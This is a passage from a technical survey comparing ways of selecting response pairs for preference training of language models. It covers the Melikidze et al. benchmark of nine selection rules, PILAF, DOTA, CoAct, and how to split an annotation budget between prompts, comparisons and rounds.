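A training experiment would show whether the labels are useful. The developer could train three copies of one policy on the same small-margin pairs: one with a single human label per pair, one with the majority of several labels, and one with labels chosen by coin toss. If single labels did no better than coin tosses, near ties would be adding noise. If they did almost as well as majority labels, pooling single labels across many pairs would be compensating for their noise. A fourth copy, trained on large-margin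 pairs that cost the same to label as the single-label set, would show which kind of pair is the better use of the labeling budget. People who hadn't supplied any training labels should judge the results, since a policy that has learned its annotators' biases would otherwise be rated higher for sharing them.

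## How the response pool and the training method change the best choice

Most of the experiments so far used different responses, annotators and training methods, so any of these could explain why two papers disagree. The benchmark that Melikidze and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning removes much of this difficulty by applying nine selection rules to the same responses, with the same annotator and starting model.

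### Nine rules on the same responses

The prompts are the roughly 60,000 in UltraFeedback, each with one response from each of 30 models. The researchers worked through them in batches of 64 and updated their reward ensemble after each batch. For each prompt, the selection rule picked a pair of responses and an AI judge labelled it.

The judge was a Qwen 3 model with 235 billion parameters, which is also one of the 30 models in the pool. It scored each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the response with the higher average won. Its verdicts matched UltraFeedback's existing labels 76.7% of the time.

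The researchers trained two models on each finished dataset. Both started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, which has had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They trained one as a policy with DPO and the other as a reward model, separate from the ensemble that had helped choose the pairs.

The DPO gain in the table is the average improvement on four benchmarks, each scored from 0 to 1: GSM8K, TruthfulQA, AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions. The next column is the average of the reported gains without AlpacaEval 2. MaxMin pairs the responses that the judge scored highest and lowest out of all 30. DeltaQwen uses no annotator and pairs a large Qwen 3 model's answer with a small one's.

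| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | DPO gain | DPO gain without AlpacaEval 2 | RewardBench 2 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.036 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback recipe | 4 | +0.036 | +0.025 | +0.287 |
| MaxMin | 30 | +0.111 | +0.052 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | +0.137 | +0.077 | +0.100 |
| InfoMax | 2 | +0.016 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | 2 | +0.023 | +0.019 | +0.224 |
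| MaxMinLCB | 2 | +0.016 | +0.013 | +0.230 |
| Double Reverse Thompson Sampling | 2 | +0.127 | +0.083 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.120 | +0.067 | +0.339 |

For DPO, all four rules that select for a wide quality gap beat random choice, which beat all three dueling bandit rules. The same was true on three other prompt collections, the largest with 272,000 prompts.

AlpacaEval 2 has a large influence on these averages because the starting model scored only 0.083 on it, which left far more room to improve than on GSM8K, where the model scored 0.758. AlpacaEval 2 accounted for about half of the total gain for Double Reverse Thompson Sampling and about two thirds for MaxMin. Without AlpacaEval 2, Double Reverse Thompson Sampling moves ahead of DeltaQwen, but the wide-gap rules still beat random choice, and random choice beats the bandit rules.

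### How firm the differences are

Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference as significant if it is at least 0.008 in the DPO average or 0.02 on RewardBench 2. By that standard, Double Reverse Thompson Sampling and DeltaUCB are tied for DPO, and the three bandit rules are also tied with one another. InfoMax and random choice are tied for reward models.

The researchers also ran their own two rules with five random seeds each. Double Reverse Thompson Sampling averaged +0.114 for DPO and +0.277 for reward models, and DeltaUCB averaged +0.101 and +0.282. All four averages are lower than the figures in the table. They still show a large advantage over random choice in DPO, but almost no advantage in reward modelling.

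Tuning may explain part of the drop. For each rule that uses the ensemble, the researchers tried combinations of settings from a grid of 12 and kept the best, once by DPO results and once by RewardBench 2. The best of 12 equally good settings would score about 1.6 standard deviations above their average by luck alone, and random choice has no settings to tune. The bandit rules had the same tuning budget and still did worse than random choice in DPO, so tuning can't explain that result.

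### Why good responses made poor pairs

The judge's scores show what each rule collected.

| Rule | Average score, preferred response | Average score, rejected response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 4.93 | 1.61 | 3.32 |
| Double Reverse Thompson Sampling | 4.75 | 1.97 | 2.78 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 2.59 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | 1.63 |
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.96 |
| UltraFeedback recipe | 4.75 | 3.81 | 0.94 |
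| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.51 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.27 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.18 |

As expected of no-regret rules, Double Thompson Sampling and MaxMinLCB selected two excellent responses for each prompt, mostly from large recent models. Double Thompson Sampling yielded better preferred responses than Double Reverse Thompson Sampling, but the policy trained on its pairs improved less than a fifth as much, presumably because its rejected responses were nearly as good as the preferred ones.

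InfoMax failed for a different reason. It often picked responses from small, older models, whose quality varies so much that the ensemble's scores for them were uncertain. Its preferred responses averaged 3.67, below the average of 4.04 for randomly chosen responses. A policy trained on these pairs often learned to favour a mediocre answer over a slightly worse one.

However, the widest gap wasn't the best, since DeltaQwen had half the gap of MaxMin and a larger DPO gain. This fits the plateau that Geng and colleagues found, although the two datasets also differ in which models wrote the responses.

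The two active wide-gap rules also need good predictions to work well. With two judgements per prompt, Double Reverse Thompson Sampling found a gap 84% as wide as the one MaxMin found with 30 judgements. But the ensemble's frozen language model was a strong reward model, Skywork Reward V2, so its features already contained a lot of information about quality. In a specialist field without such a model, the same rule would probably find narrower gaps, at least at first.

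### What reward models need

The methods rank quite differently for reward models than for DPO. DeltaQwen had the best DPO result and by far the worst reward model. InfoMax was near the bottom for DPO but beat random choice for reward models on three of the four prompt collections.

Melikidze and colleagues conclude that, for training a reward model, variety matters more than a wide gap between the two responses in a pair. A policy can benefit from the same contrast repeated thousands of times, as long as the preferred responses are better, but a reward model has to rank many kinds of responses, including kinds that one pair of models never produces. If every preferred response comes from one Qwen model and every rejected response from another, the reward model can fit the labels by learning to recognise which model wrote each response, which helps very little when it has to compare two answers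 from other models.

DeltaQwen's labels might also be part of the problem, because nobody checked whether the larger model's answer was better. Having the judge label the same Qwen pairs would show how much of the deficit comes from wrong labels and how much from a lack of variety.

Wide quality gaps between paired responses do no harm if the responses come from many models. Averaged over the four prompt collections, MaxMin improved RewardBench 2 scores by 0.328, compared with 0.287 for InfoMax and 0.283 for random choice. These results suggest that reward models need varied responses, but that variety doesn't replace a quality gap.

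They also help reconcile the failure of the bandit rules with Zhao and Jun's success in training reward models on uncertain pairs, since a rule can be useful for one purpose and poor for the other.

A good RewardBench 2 score does not guarantee useful labels. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored 0.839 on that benchmark, compared with 0.744 for the Qwen judge. But when Melikidze and colleagues used the Skywork model as the annotator in early experiments, the trained policies were significantly worse.

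### The ranking under IPO and SimPO

The researchers then trained policies on the same datasets with two alternatives to DPO. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. If m is the implicit reward margin in favour of the labelled winner, Yang and colleagues write its loss as

IPO loss = (m − 1)²

Unlike DPO, IPO pulls every margin towards the same target. SimPO drops the reference model, divides the log probability of each response by its length, and requires the winner to lead by a margin γ:

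SimPO loss = −log σ(β log π(y_w | x)/|y_w| − β log π(y_l | x)/|y_l| − γ)

The table gives the average gain on the four benchmarks and, in the columns marked "other three", the average without AlpacaEval 2.

| Rule | IPO | IPO, other three | SimPO | SimPO, other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.123 | +0.027 | +0.166 | +0.057 |
| UltraFeedback recipe | +0.135 | +0.041 | +0.181 | +0.053 |
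| MaxMin | +0.151 | +0.063 | +0.148 | +0.044 |
| DeltaQwen | +0.098 | +0.040 | +0.145 | +0.049 |
| InfoMax | −0.264 | −0.324 | +0.013 | +0.005 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | +0.128 | +0.012 | +0.103 | −0.041 |
| MaxMinLCB | +0.007 | +0.005 | +0.007 | +0.003 |
| Double Reverse Thompson Sampling | +0.158 | +0.064 | +0.181 | +0.070 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.126 | +0.057 | +0.175 | +0.064 |

DeltaQwen ranks first under DPO but seventh under IPO and sixth under SimPO. Melikidze and colleagues again point to its lack of variety as the cause. Random choice nearly catches up with the best rules. Under SimPO it trails Double Reverse Thompson Sampling by 0.015, equal to the standard deviation they measured across five SimPO runs on another dataset.

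AlpacaEval 2 dominates the IPO averages even more than the DPO averages. Double Thompson Sampling gained 0.480 on AlpacaEval 2 under IPO, which makes it appear to recover, but it lost 0.070 on IFEval. The InfoMax run under IPO seems to have collapsed, since its GSM8K score fell from 0.758 to almost zero.

It isn't clear why random pairs do so much better with these methods. The researchers tuned each method separately, so the loss functions were not the only difference. For IPO they chose a penalty constant of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO, which let the policy move further from the reference model. Weak contrasts might be enough to improve a policy that is freer to move. A developer who plans to use SimPO therefore has less reason to use an elaborate selection rule. If the training method is still undecided, Double Reverse Thompson Sampling is the safest choice.

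### Changing only the pool

Melikidze and colleagues also kept Double Reverse Thompson Sampling and DPO fixed and changed which models supplied the responses.

| Models in the pool | DPO gain | DPO gain without AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | +0.112 | +0.069 |
| 15 largest | +0.017 | +0.002 |
| 15 smallest | +0.073 | +0.062 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | +0.090 | +0.070 |

With responses from only the 15 largest models (at least 27 billion parameters each), the rule did no better than the bandit rules did with all 30 models. The rule is designed to pick a weak response, but such a pool seldom contains one. Geng and colleagues had a similar problem with pairs of large models.

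Using a third of the responses, ten models from the two extremes matched the full pool on the three benchmarks other than AlpacaEval 2. The choice of models can therefore matter as much as the rule. But the researchers tested only one rule on the smaller pools, so another rule might do better on the 15 largest models.

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared response pools from one model with pools from several. They used a reward model to pick the best and worst responses to each of 10,000 prompts. The responses came from the policy itself, from six models of similar size including the policy, or from 11 models that also included GPT-4o and four larger open models. They trained six policies from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

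The choice of pool made no difference to average scores on general benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.58 with each of the three pools, Mistral 7B 0.50 and Qwen 2.5 7B 0.63. These figures don't support the abstract's claim that responses from several models improve general performance. Most of the benchmarks test knowledge or common sense, which preference training may hardly change.

The response pool had a large effect on safety. Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure with safety prompts, then tested the policies on harmful requests and counted the answers that GPT-4o rated as most harmful. Policies trained on their own responses gave the fewest such answers, and those trained on mixed pools gave more. Policies gave the most when they were trained without selection, on pairs that always preferred a stronger model's answer to the policy's own.

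The researchers suggest that the policy learns the style of the preferred answers instead of learning to refuse. When GPT-4o wrote the preferred answers and the policy wrote the rejected ones, a linear classifier could easily tell them apart, and the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps. These results are less direct evidence about mixed pools, where a reward model chooses the pair and either model's answer can win.

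Still, it is a reason for caution about the 30-model results. Each model supplied one response per prompt, so every pair compared two different models, and none of the four DPO benchmarks tests responses to harmful requests. A developer collecting safety preferences should at least try a pool of responses sampled from the policy itself.

### Choosing pairs for their effect on the policy

The rules compared so far rank pairs by their scores or by the uncertainty of those scores. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski et al., 2025) starts from the policy's goal, which is to earn a high true reward without straying far from the reference model. The DPO loss instead measures how well the policy predicts the labels, so reducing it doesn't always move the policy in the best direction.

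Suppose the policy's implicit margin for a pair is m and the true gap is m*. To improve the true objective, the pair should move the policy in proportion to the error, m* − m. Averaged over possible labels, a DPO update is instead proportional to

σ(m*) − σ(m) ≈ σ′(m) · (m* − m)

The factor σ′(m), familiar from optimal design, shrinks as the margin grows, so DPO gives too little weight to errors on pairs with wide margins. A developer can correct this by collecting such pairs more often. The factor cancels if the sampling rate is proportional to

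1/σ′(m) = 2 + e^m + e^(−m)

Feng and colleagues build this correction into the way the policy generates responses. For half the pairs, both responses come from the ordinary policy. For the other half, one response comes from an optimistic version of the policy and one from a pessimistic version. These versions combine the logits of the policy and the reference model, which are their raw scores for each possible next token:

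optimistic logits = (1 + β) · policy logits − β · reference logits

pessimistic logits = (1 − β) · policy logits + β · reference logits

The researchers prove that an exact version of this scheme aligns the DPO gradient with the gradient of the true objective, apart from a second-order error. The practical version uses about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary sampling to generate a pair, but needs the same number of labels.

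PILAF generates new pairs instead of choosing from a pool, but the same correction could work as a selection rule. A developer would draw each pair from an on-policy pool with probability proportional to 2 + e^m + e^(−m), which would favour wide margins without ruling out near ties. If the scores in the invented example were implicit rewards, this rule would pick A and D 35% of the time, B and D 29%, and A and B only 6%. Feng and colleagues didn't test this version.

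Another of their results seems to favour near ties. A label gives the most information about the policy's weights when the two responses are similar in true quality but have very different gradients. The two results are compatible because PILAF collects more wide-margin labels to make up for the smaller amount of information in each.

### A test of the largest implicit margin

The PILAF experiments also directly test the largest-margin rule within a prompt. For this baseline, Feng and colleagues sampled eight responses and had the annotator compare only the ones with the highest and lowest implicit rewards.

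They trained Llama 3.1 8B on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, with a Skywork reward model as the annotator. In the iterative setting, they collected all of a round's labels before training on them, while in the online setting they collected new labels at every training step. The objective is the average reward minus 0.1 times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model, so higher is better.

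| Sampling method | Reward, iterative | Divergence, iterative | Objective, iterative | Reward, online | Divergence, online | Objective, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary samples | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Largest margin of eight | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

PILAF reached the best objective value in both settings. In the iterative setting, it matched the final rewards of the other methods with about 40% less training. But the same reward model labelled the pairs and scored the policies, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not yet tested PILAF with human labels or larger models.

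The largest-margin rule did slightly better than ordinary sampling on the objective, but only because the policy stayed closer to the reference model. Its reward was about the same as that of ordinary sampling in the iterative setting and lower in the online one. These results partly agree with those of Yang and colleagues, whose measure did not penalize divergence. In both studies, the implicit margin seems to be a poor way to choose pairs with useful contrasts.

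### What could reverse the ranking

Yang and colleagues got their best results by annotating pairs with small predicted margins, while Melikidze and colleagues got theirs with large-margin pairs. The two groups' experiments differ in at least four ways.

| | Yang and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | Eight from the policy being trained | One from each of 30 other models |
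| Source of the margin | The policy's implicit reward | An ensemble built on a strong reward model |
| Annotator | PairRM | A large Qwen 3 judge |
| Stage of training | After supervised fine-tuning and a round of DPO | After supervised fine-tuning only |

The source of the margin is the most likely explanation. Xiao and colleagues also sampled all their responses from the policy being trained, but they used a reward model's scores to form the pairs. Pairs with wide score gaps clearly performed better, so sampling from a single policy isn't enough to make near ties the better choice.

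*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins* supports this explanation by comparing both kinds of margin on the same data. In its examples, a pair with two large margins looks valuable by the reward model's margin but worthless by the implicit one. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the top 40% of pairs ranked by each margin and by an alignment potential score that combines the two. Selecting pairs by the combined score worked better than using either margin alone.

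The combination has to use absolute margins. In one example, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one, while the policy's margin was 5.5 in favor of the right answer. Subtracting the signed margins gives 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so the pair would rank among the most valuable. Subtracting the absolute margins gives only 0.7. Choosing the pairs on which the reward model and the policy disagree most can therefore select the reward model's mistakes.

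The pool probably affects how much a wide-gap rule helps. Double Reverse Thompson Sampling lost most of its benefit when the pool contained only large models. A pool from one policy could have the same problem if its responses are all about equally good.

The best choice of pairs can change if the annotator disagrees with the model that predicts the margins. *Less is More* found that the widest-margin pairs according to one strong reward model can be ambiguous according to another with a similar benchmark score. Melikidze and colleagues limited this problem by training the ensemble on the judge's labels. Yang and colleagues started with a policy trained on UltraFeedback, presumably with its original labels, and then used PairRM as the annotator. This could be one reason why the policy's largest margins were wrong so often.

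The stage of training may also matter, but it is unlikely on its own to explain why the largest-margin rule did so badly for Yang and colleagues. A policy that has been through DPO may already have learned the obvious contrasts, but Feng and colleagues also started after a first round of DPO, and the rule did no clear harm in their iterative test.

None of these studies compares small margins with large ones while changing only one of the four conditions at a time. The most useful test would repeat the experiment by Yang and colleagues with the same eight responses, PairRM and starting policy, but take the margins from an ensemble trained on PairRM's labels. If the largest margins then produced the better policy, the source of the margin would explain the reversal. The next step, if the smallest margins still produced the better policy, would be to replace the eight responses with answers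 from many models.

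## Dividing a budget between prompts, responses, comparisons and rounds

Besides choosing which responses to compare, a developer has to decide how many prompts to use, how many responses to sample and annotate for each, and when to buy the labels. The data for M prompts cost

total cost = M · (N·g + N·s + R·a)

N is the number of responses sampled per prompt, and R is the number the annotator reads. Generating a response costs g, scoring it for selection costs s, and having an annotator read it costs a. Setting the annotation cost per response makes sense because annotators seem to spend most of their time reading, even on close pairs.

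Suppose a developer has $10,000 for annotation and samples eight responses per prompt. Generating a response costs $0.002, paying someone to read it costs $0.50, and scoring is free.

| Plan | Annotation cost per prompt | Prompts covered | Total generation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge all eight responses | $4 | 2,500 | $40 |
| Judge a selected pair | $1 | 10,000 | $160 |

Selecting pairs lets the developer cover four times as many prompts for an extra $120 in generation. But the pairs may be worse, because the developer relies on a selection rule to predict which responses are best and worst instead of judging all eight to find out.

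### When generation or scoring is expensive

The next table gives the total cost per prompt at other prices. It adds a third plan, in which the developer samples only two responses and has them compared without scoring either.

| Situation | g | s | a | All eight | Selected pair | Random pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $0.002 | $0 | $0.50 | $4.016 | $1.016 | $1.004 |
| Expensive generation | $1 | $0 | $0.50 | $12 | $9 | $3 |
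| Expensive scoring | $0.002 | $0.40 | $0.50 | $4.016 | $4.216 | $1.004 |
| Cheap AI judge | $0.002 | $0 | $0.001 | $0.024 | $0.018 | $0.006 |

Generating a response might cost $1 if a coding agent has to work on it for a long time. Expensive generation shrinks the advantage of a selected pair over judging all eight responses, but can't reverse it, because both plans generate all eight. Expensive scoring can reverse it. Judging all eight becomes cheaper once scoring a response costs more than three quarters as much as having it read, or $0.375 in this example.

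Random pairs are more likely to be the better choice when generation is expensive or the judge is cheap. One selected pair then costs as much as three random pairs, so it has to improve the model as much as those three would. Selection also has to make up for the extra processing time that *Random Is Hard to Beat* measured.

### Rankings and single pairs

An annotator who reads all eight responses could also rank them, which would label all 28 pairs at once. For InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, OpenAI had people rank four to nine responses per prompt (Ouyang et al., 2022, *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*). When the researchers shuffled all the resulting pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, since each response could appear in up to eight pairs. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together prevented the overfitting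 and took less computation.

The 28 pairs from a ranking of eight responses are not independent evidence, because the seven comparisons between neighbours determine the other 21. If A beats B and B beats C, the ranking implies that A beats C. Eight responses have 40,320 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most 15.3 bits of information, whereas 28 independent comparisons could carry up to 28 bits. An annotator who misunderstands the prompt may also get many of the pairs wrong at once.

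Even so, a ranking can be good value. Reading eight responses costs $4, the same as reading four separate pairs, which provide at most 4 bits in total. This comparison slightly overstates the value of rankings because it leaves out the annotator's time for sorting, which can take 16 comparisons for eight responses.

The main drawback is that all the information concerns one prompt. Suppose a developer wants to know how much people like answers that cite sources, averaged over many kinds of prompt. The preference varies between prompts with variance τ², and single comparisons vary around each prompt's average with variance ω². With k independent comparisons on each of M prompts,

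variance of the estimate = τ²/M + ω²/(M·k)

More comparisons per prompt reduce only the second term, while more prompts reduce both. If adding a prompt costs c₁ and each comparison costs c₂, the best number of comparisons per prompt is

k = √((c₁/c₂) · (ω²/τ²))

Suppose ω² is four times τ² and a comparison costs $1. If the only cost of a prompt is the $0.016 spent generating eight responses, the formula gives 0.25 comparisons per prompt, so the developer should buy the minimum of one. If an expert also charges about $4 to write each prompt, the best number is four. Several comparisons per prompt therefore make most sense when prompts or responses are expensive.

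In the main DPO test by Melikidze and colleagues, Double Reverse Thompson Sampling did slightly better with 120,000 judgements than judging all 30 responses per prompt with 1.8 million. But both methods used the same number of prompts, so the test doesn't show which works better with the same number of judgements. With 120,000 judgements, a developer could judge all the responses to 4,000 prompts, and 4,000 pairs with very wide quality gaps might be enough to get much of the improvement.

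### How many selected pairs are enough

Melikidze and colleagues also trained models on smaller parts of each dataset. For DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by Double Reverse Thompson Sampling or DeltaUCB gave better results than 60,000 pairs chosen at random, by the UltraFeedback recipe, or by any of the dueling bandit rules. One selected pair was therefore worth at least six random ones in this test. AlpacaEval 2 strongly influences the averages behind this result, so the ratio could be smaller on other tasks.

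Active selection saved much less annotation for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on a full dataset collected without it. With IPO and SimPO, random pairs also gave good policies, but only with large datasets.

These figures count only labels, not all the computing required. Melikidze and colleagues generated and judged all the responses in advance, and each step took about half of the computing time. In practice, a developer could skip most of the judging but would still have to generate 30 responses per prompt.

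The next table applies the prices from the invented example and again treats scoring as free.

| Plan | Responses generated | Responses read | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 random pairs | 120,000 | 120,000 | $60,240 |
| 10,000 selected pairs for DPO | 300,000 | 20,000 | $10,600 |
| 40,000 selected pairs for a reward model | 1,200,000 | 80,000 | $42,400 |

For DPO, selecting 10,000 pairs is cheaper than buying 60,000 random ones as long as generating a response costs less than about $0.28. For a reward model, the limit is only about $0.02, and long answers from the largest models in the pool could exceed it.

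A smaller pool would reduce the number of responses needed. With the ten-model pool from Melikidze and colleagues, 10,000 selected pairs would require 100,000 responses, which is less than the number required for 60,000 random pairs. However, they tested this pool only with the full set of prompts.

### Choosing prompts before generating responses

Generating responses only for promising prompts saves even more. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, propose a method called DOTA that does this in four steps:

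1. Generate two responses for each of a random 3% of the prompts and have the annotator label the pairs.
2. Use these pairs to fine-tune an embedding model, so that the embedding of a prompt alone is close to the embedding of the prompt with its responses. Prompts that would produce similar pairs should then have similar embeddings.
3. Divide all the prompts into clusters with K-means. For Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, this gave 125 clusters.
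4. Pick a cluster, sample some of its prompts, generate two responses for each, and buy the labels. Update the cluster's score and repeat until 30% of the prompts have pairs, then train the policy on them.

Step 4 is a bandit problem in which the clusters are the slot machines. A cluster's score is the average "preference perplexity" of its labelled pairs, plus a bonus if DOTA has rarely sampled it. For one pair, the preference perplexity is

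log π(y_l | x) − log π(y_w | x)

The measure is positive when the policy is more likely to produce the losing response than the winning one, so DOTA looks for kinds of prompts on which the policy still favours the losing response. The measure requires a label, but no labels are wasted because DOTA trains on every pair it has labelled in step 4.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a higher preference perplexity means a larger DPO gradient, but their derivation doesn't establish this. It shows only that the DPO gradient is roughly β/2 times the gradient of the preference perplexity when the policy is close to the reference model. A function can have a large value and a small gradient, so a high perplexity doesn't imply a large DPO gradient.

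The measure also depends on length. Suppose the policy gives the tokens in both responses an average log probability of −1. If the winner has 300 tokens and the loser 200, the preference perplexity is 100, although both responses are equally likely per token. DOTA could therefore favour clusters in which longer answers tend to win. Zhang and colleagues leave out length normalisation because they want to measure the preference over the whole response.

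The practical results are better than the theory. The researchers trained three models with online DPO for three rounds, using a Skywork reward model as the annotator. The table lists total computation in units of 10¹⁸ operations and separate average scores for nine benchmarks with objective answers and four sets of open-ended questions.

| Model | Prompts used per round | Computation | Objective benchmarks | Open-ended questions |
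|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Random 30% | 5.82 | 39.25 | 57.21 |
| Llama 3 8B | All | 19.80 | 42.43 | 61.95 |
| Llama 3 8B | 30% chosen by DOTA | 5.97 | 42.79 | 61.88 |
| Qwen3 4B | Random 30% | 3.29 | 49.44 | 69.20 |
| Qwen3 4B | All | 10.95 | 52.90 | 72.68 |
| Qwen3 4B | 30% chosen by DOTA | 3.42 | 52.60 | 73.00 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Random 30% | 1.76 | 42.89 | 69.21 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | All | 6.31 | 45.79 | 73.72 |
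| Qwen3 1.7B | 30% chosen by DOTA | 1.88 | 45.57 | 72.93 |

Using all the prompts instead of a random 30% clearly helped every model, which is evidence for covering more prompts when each has only one pair. DOTA got about the same improvement with less than a third of the computation. Generating pairs for every prompt and then training on the 30% with the highest preference perplexity took almost twice as much computation as DOTA and was no better overall.

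Exploring different clusters seems to matter. Llama 3 8B averaged 40.87 on the objective benchmarks when the researchers always sampled from the cluster with the highest average so far, and 39.65 when they sampled the same number of prompts from every cluster.

The value of the first two steps is less clear. In one test, clustering with the original embedding model gave the same accuracy as random choice to two decimal places for all three models, which is suspicious. In another, selection without the warm-up scored 1 to 3 points higher than random choice on open-ended questions. The tasks differ, so these results aren't strictly contradictory.

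Zhang and colleagues measured DOTA's computation but not what annotators would be paid. With a pool of 10,000 prompts and three rounds, DOTA would need about 9,300 labels, while using every prompt in every round would need 30,000. At $1 per pair, that would save $20,700. But DOTA uses the latest labels to decide which cluster to sample next, so human annotators would have to return labels many times within each round.

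### Adding the model's own labels

A developer can also get more labeled pairs from the same budget by letting the model label the ones it is probably right about. Xu and colleagues do this with CoAct, a method for tasks with a definite final answer. The model generates eight solutions to each problem, and CoAct counts how many reach each answer. It then pairs a solution that reaches the most common answer with one that reaches the least common, and provisionally labels the first as the winner.

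CoAct collects 300 labels per round and divides them between two groups of response pairs. Some go to the pairs with the least agreement on the winning answer. The rest go to high-agreement pairs on problems unlike those where earlier labels confirmed the model's choice, since the model may be repeating a mistake there. In the last round on GSM8K, 82.56% of the pairs chosen in this second way were wrong, compared with 70.42% when the researchers chose the pairs with the lowest agreement from the same high-agreement group.

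The remaining high-agreement pairs keep the model's own labels. CoAct also shows the model some problems it has answered correctly, asks it to write similar ones, and labels those by agreement too.

The table compares CoAct after four rounds with the best method that used only bought labels. All methods bought the same number of labels.

| Model and task | Best with bought labels only (%) | CoAct (%) |
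|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 39.41 | 43.58 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 13.07 | 14.46 |
| Llama 3 8B, WebInstruct | 14.87 | 15.97 |
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 94.58 | 94.84 |
| Qwen3 4B, MATH | 70.89 | 75.71 |
| Qwen3 4B, WebInstruct | 52.48 | 53.96 |

CoAct did best in all six settings, but it led by 0.3 to 4.8 points, not the 4 to 8 points that Xu and colleagues claim. On WebInstruct, each lead was about two problems.

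They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed to the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Training data | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) | WebInstruct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought labels only | 36.38 | 11.95 | 13.53 |
| Bought labels and new problems | 39.85 | 13.34 | 13.89 |
| Bought labels and the model's own labels | 41.23 | 12.12 | 15.21 |
| All three | 43.58 | 14.46 | 15.97 |

With bought labels alone, CoAct did worse on every task than the simpler rule of filtering by entropy and then choosing the smallest margins. Its advantage therefore comes from the additional free data, not from better choices of which labels to buy. A developer could probably add such data to other selection rules too.

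Xu and colleagues give a formula for comparing the model's own labels with purchased ones. If a fraction ε of the model's labels are wrong at random, each is worth (1 − 2ε)² of a correct purchased label. With 20% errors, 1,000 model labels are worth 360 purchased ones, and with 40% errors they are worth 40.

CoAct treats the model's most frequent answer as correct, however, so the model's errors aren't random. This is a problem when the model is weak. Llama 3 8B solved only 4.62% of the MATH problems before training. After the first round, it solved 8.46% with CoAct and 11.44% with random choice. The method is also hard to apply to open-ended prompts, where eight good responses may not share a final answer.

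### Spending early or late

Yang and colleagues tested whether to spend more of a budget in early or late rounds. They split 30,000 prompts across three rounds in three ways, always using the smallest-margin rule. The table gives win rates against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Plan | Prompts per round | Judged by PairRM (%) | Judged by GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 | 19.06 | 12.05 |
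| Equal | 10,000, 10,000, 10,000 | 19.57 | 13.11 |
| Falling | 15,000, 10,000, 5,000 | 19.41 | 13.49 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the falling plan is slightly better than the equal one and much better than the rising one. They suggest that more data in the first round gives a better policy, which produces better responses for later rounds.

The differences are too small to support this ranking. With 805 questions, each win rate has a standard error of more than 1 point. The falling plan beat the rising one by 1.44 points (about 12 questions) with GPT-4 as judge, and by 0.35 points (about three questions) with PairRM, which had supplied the training labels. The equal plan was best under one judge and the falling plan under the other. If the policies' results on each question were independent, a difference of 1.44 points would be twice its standard error only with about 4,400 questions.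 The developer would also need several training runs per plan, but Yang and colleagues report only one result for each.

They also leave the number of labels unclear. Their selection rule keeps half of the pairs in each round, which would give 15,000 labels in total, but they describe training on 30,000 examples.

The test is therefore weak evidence against saving most of the budget for the last round, and it gives no good reason to prefer the falling plan to equal shares. One argument for spending later is that selection rules rely on poor predictions at first. For example, Muldrew and colleagues' largest-margin rule showed no clear advantage over random choice after its first 128 labels. A developer who spends most of the budget before the predictions are useful may gain little from selection.

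More rounds keep the scores up to date, but each one requires retraining and waiting for labels. Melikidze and colleagues updated their ensemble after every 64 prompts, or about 940 times for the whole dataset. This is practical with an AI judge, but if human annotators took a day to return each batch, labeling the dataset would take more than two and a half years. Developers who use human annotators would need much larger batches. Melikidze and colleagues used batches of 64 in all their experiments, so they didn't measure how much of the advantage over random choice would remain with larger ones.
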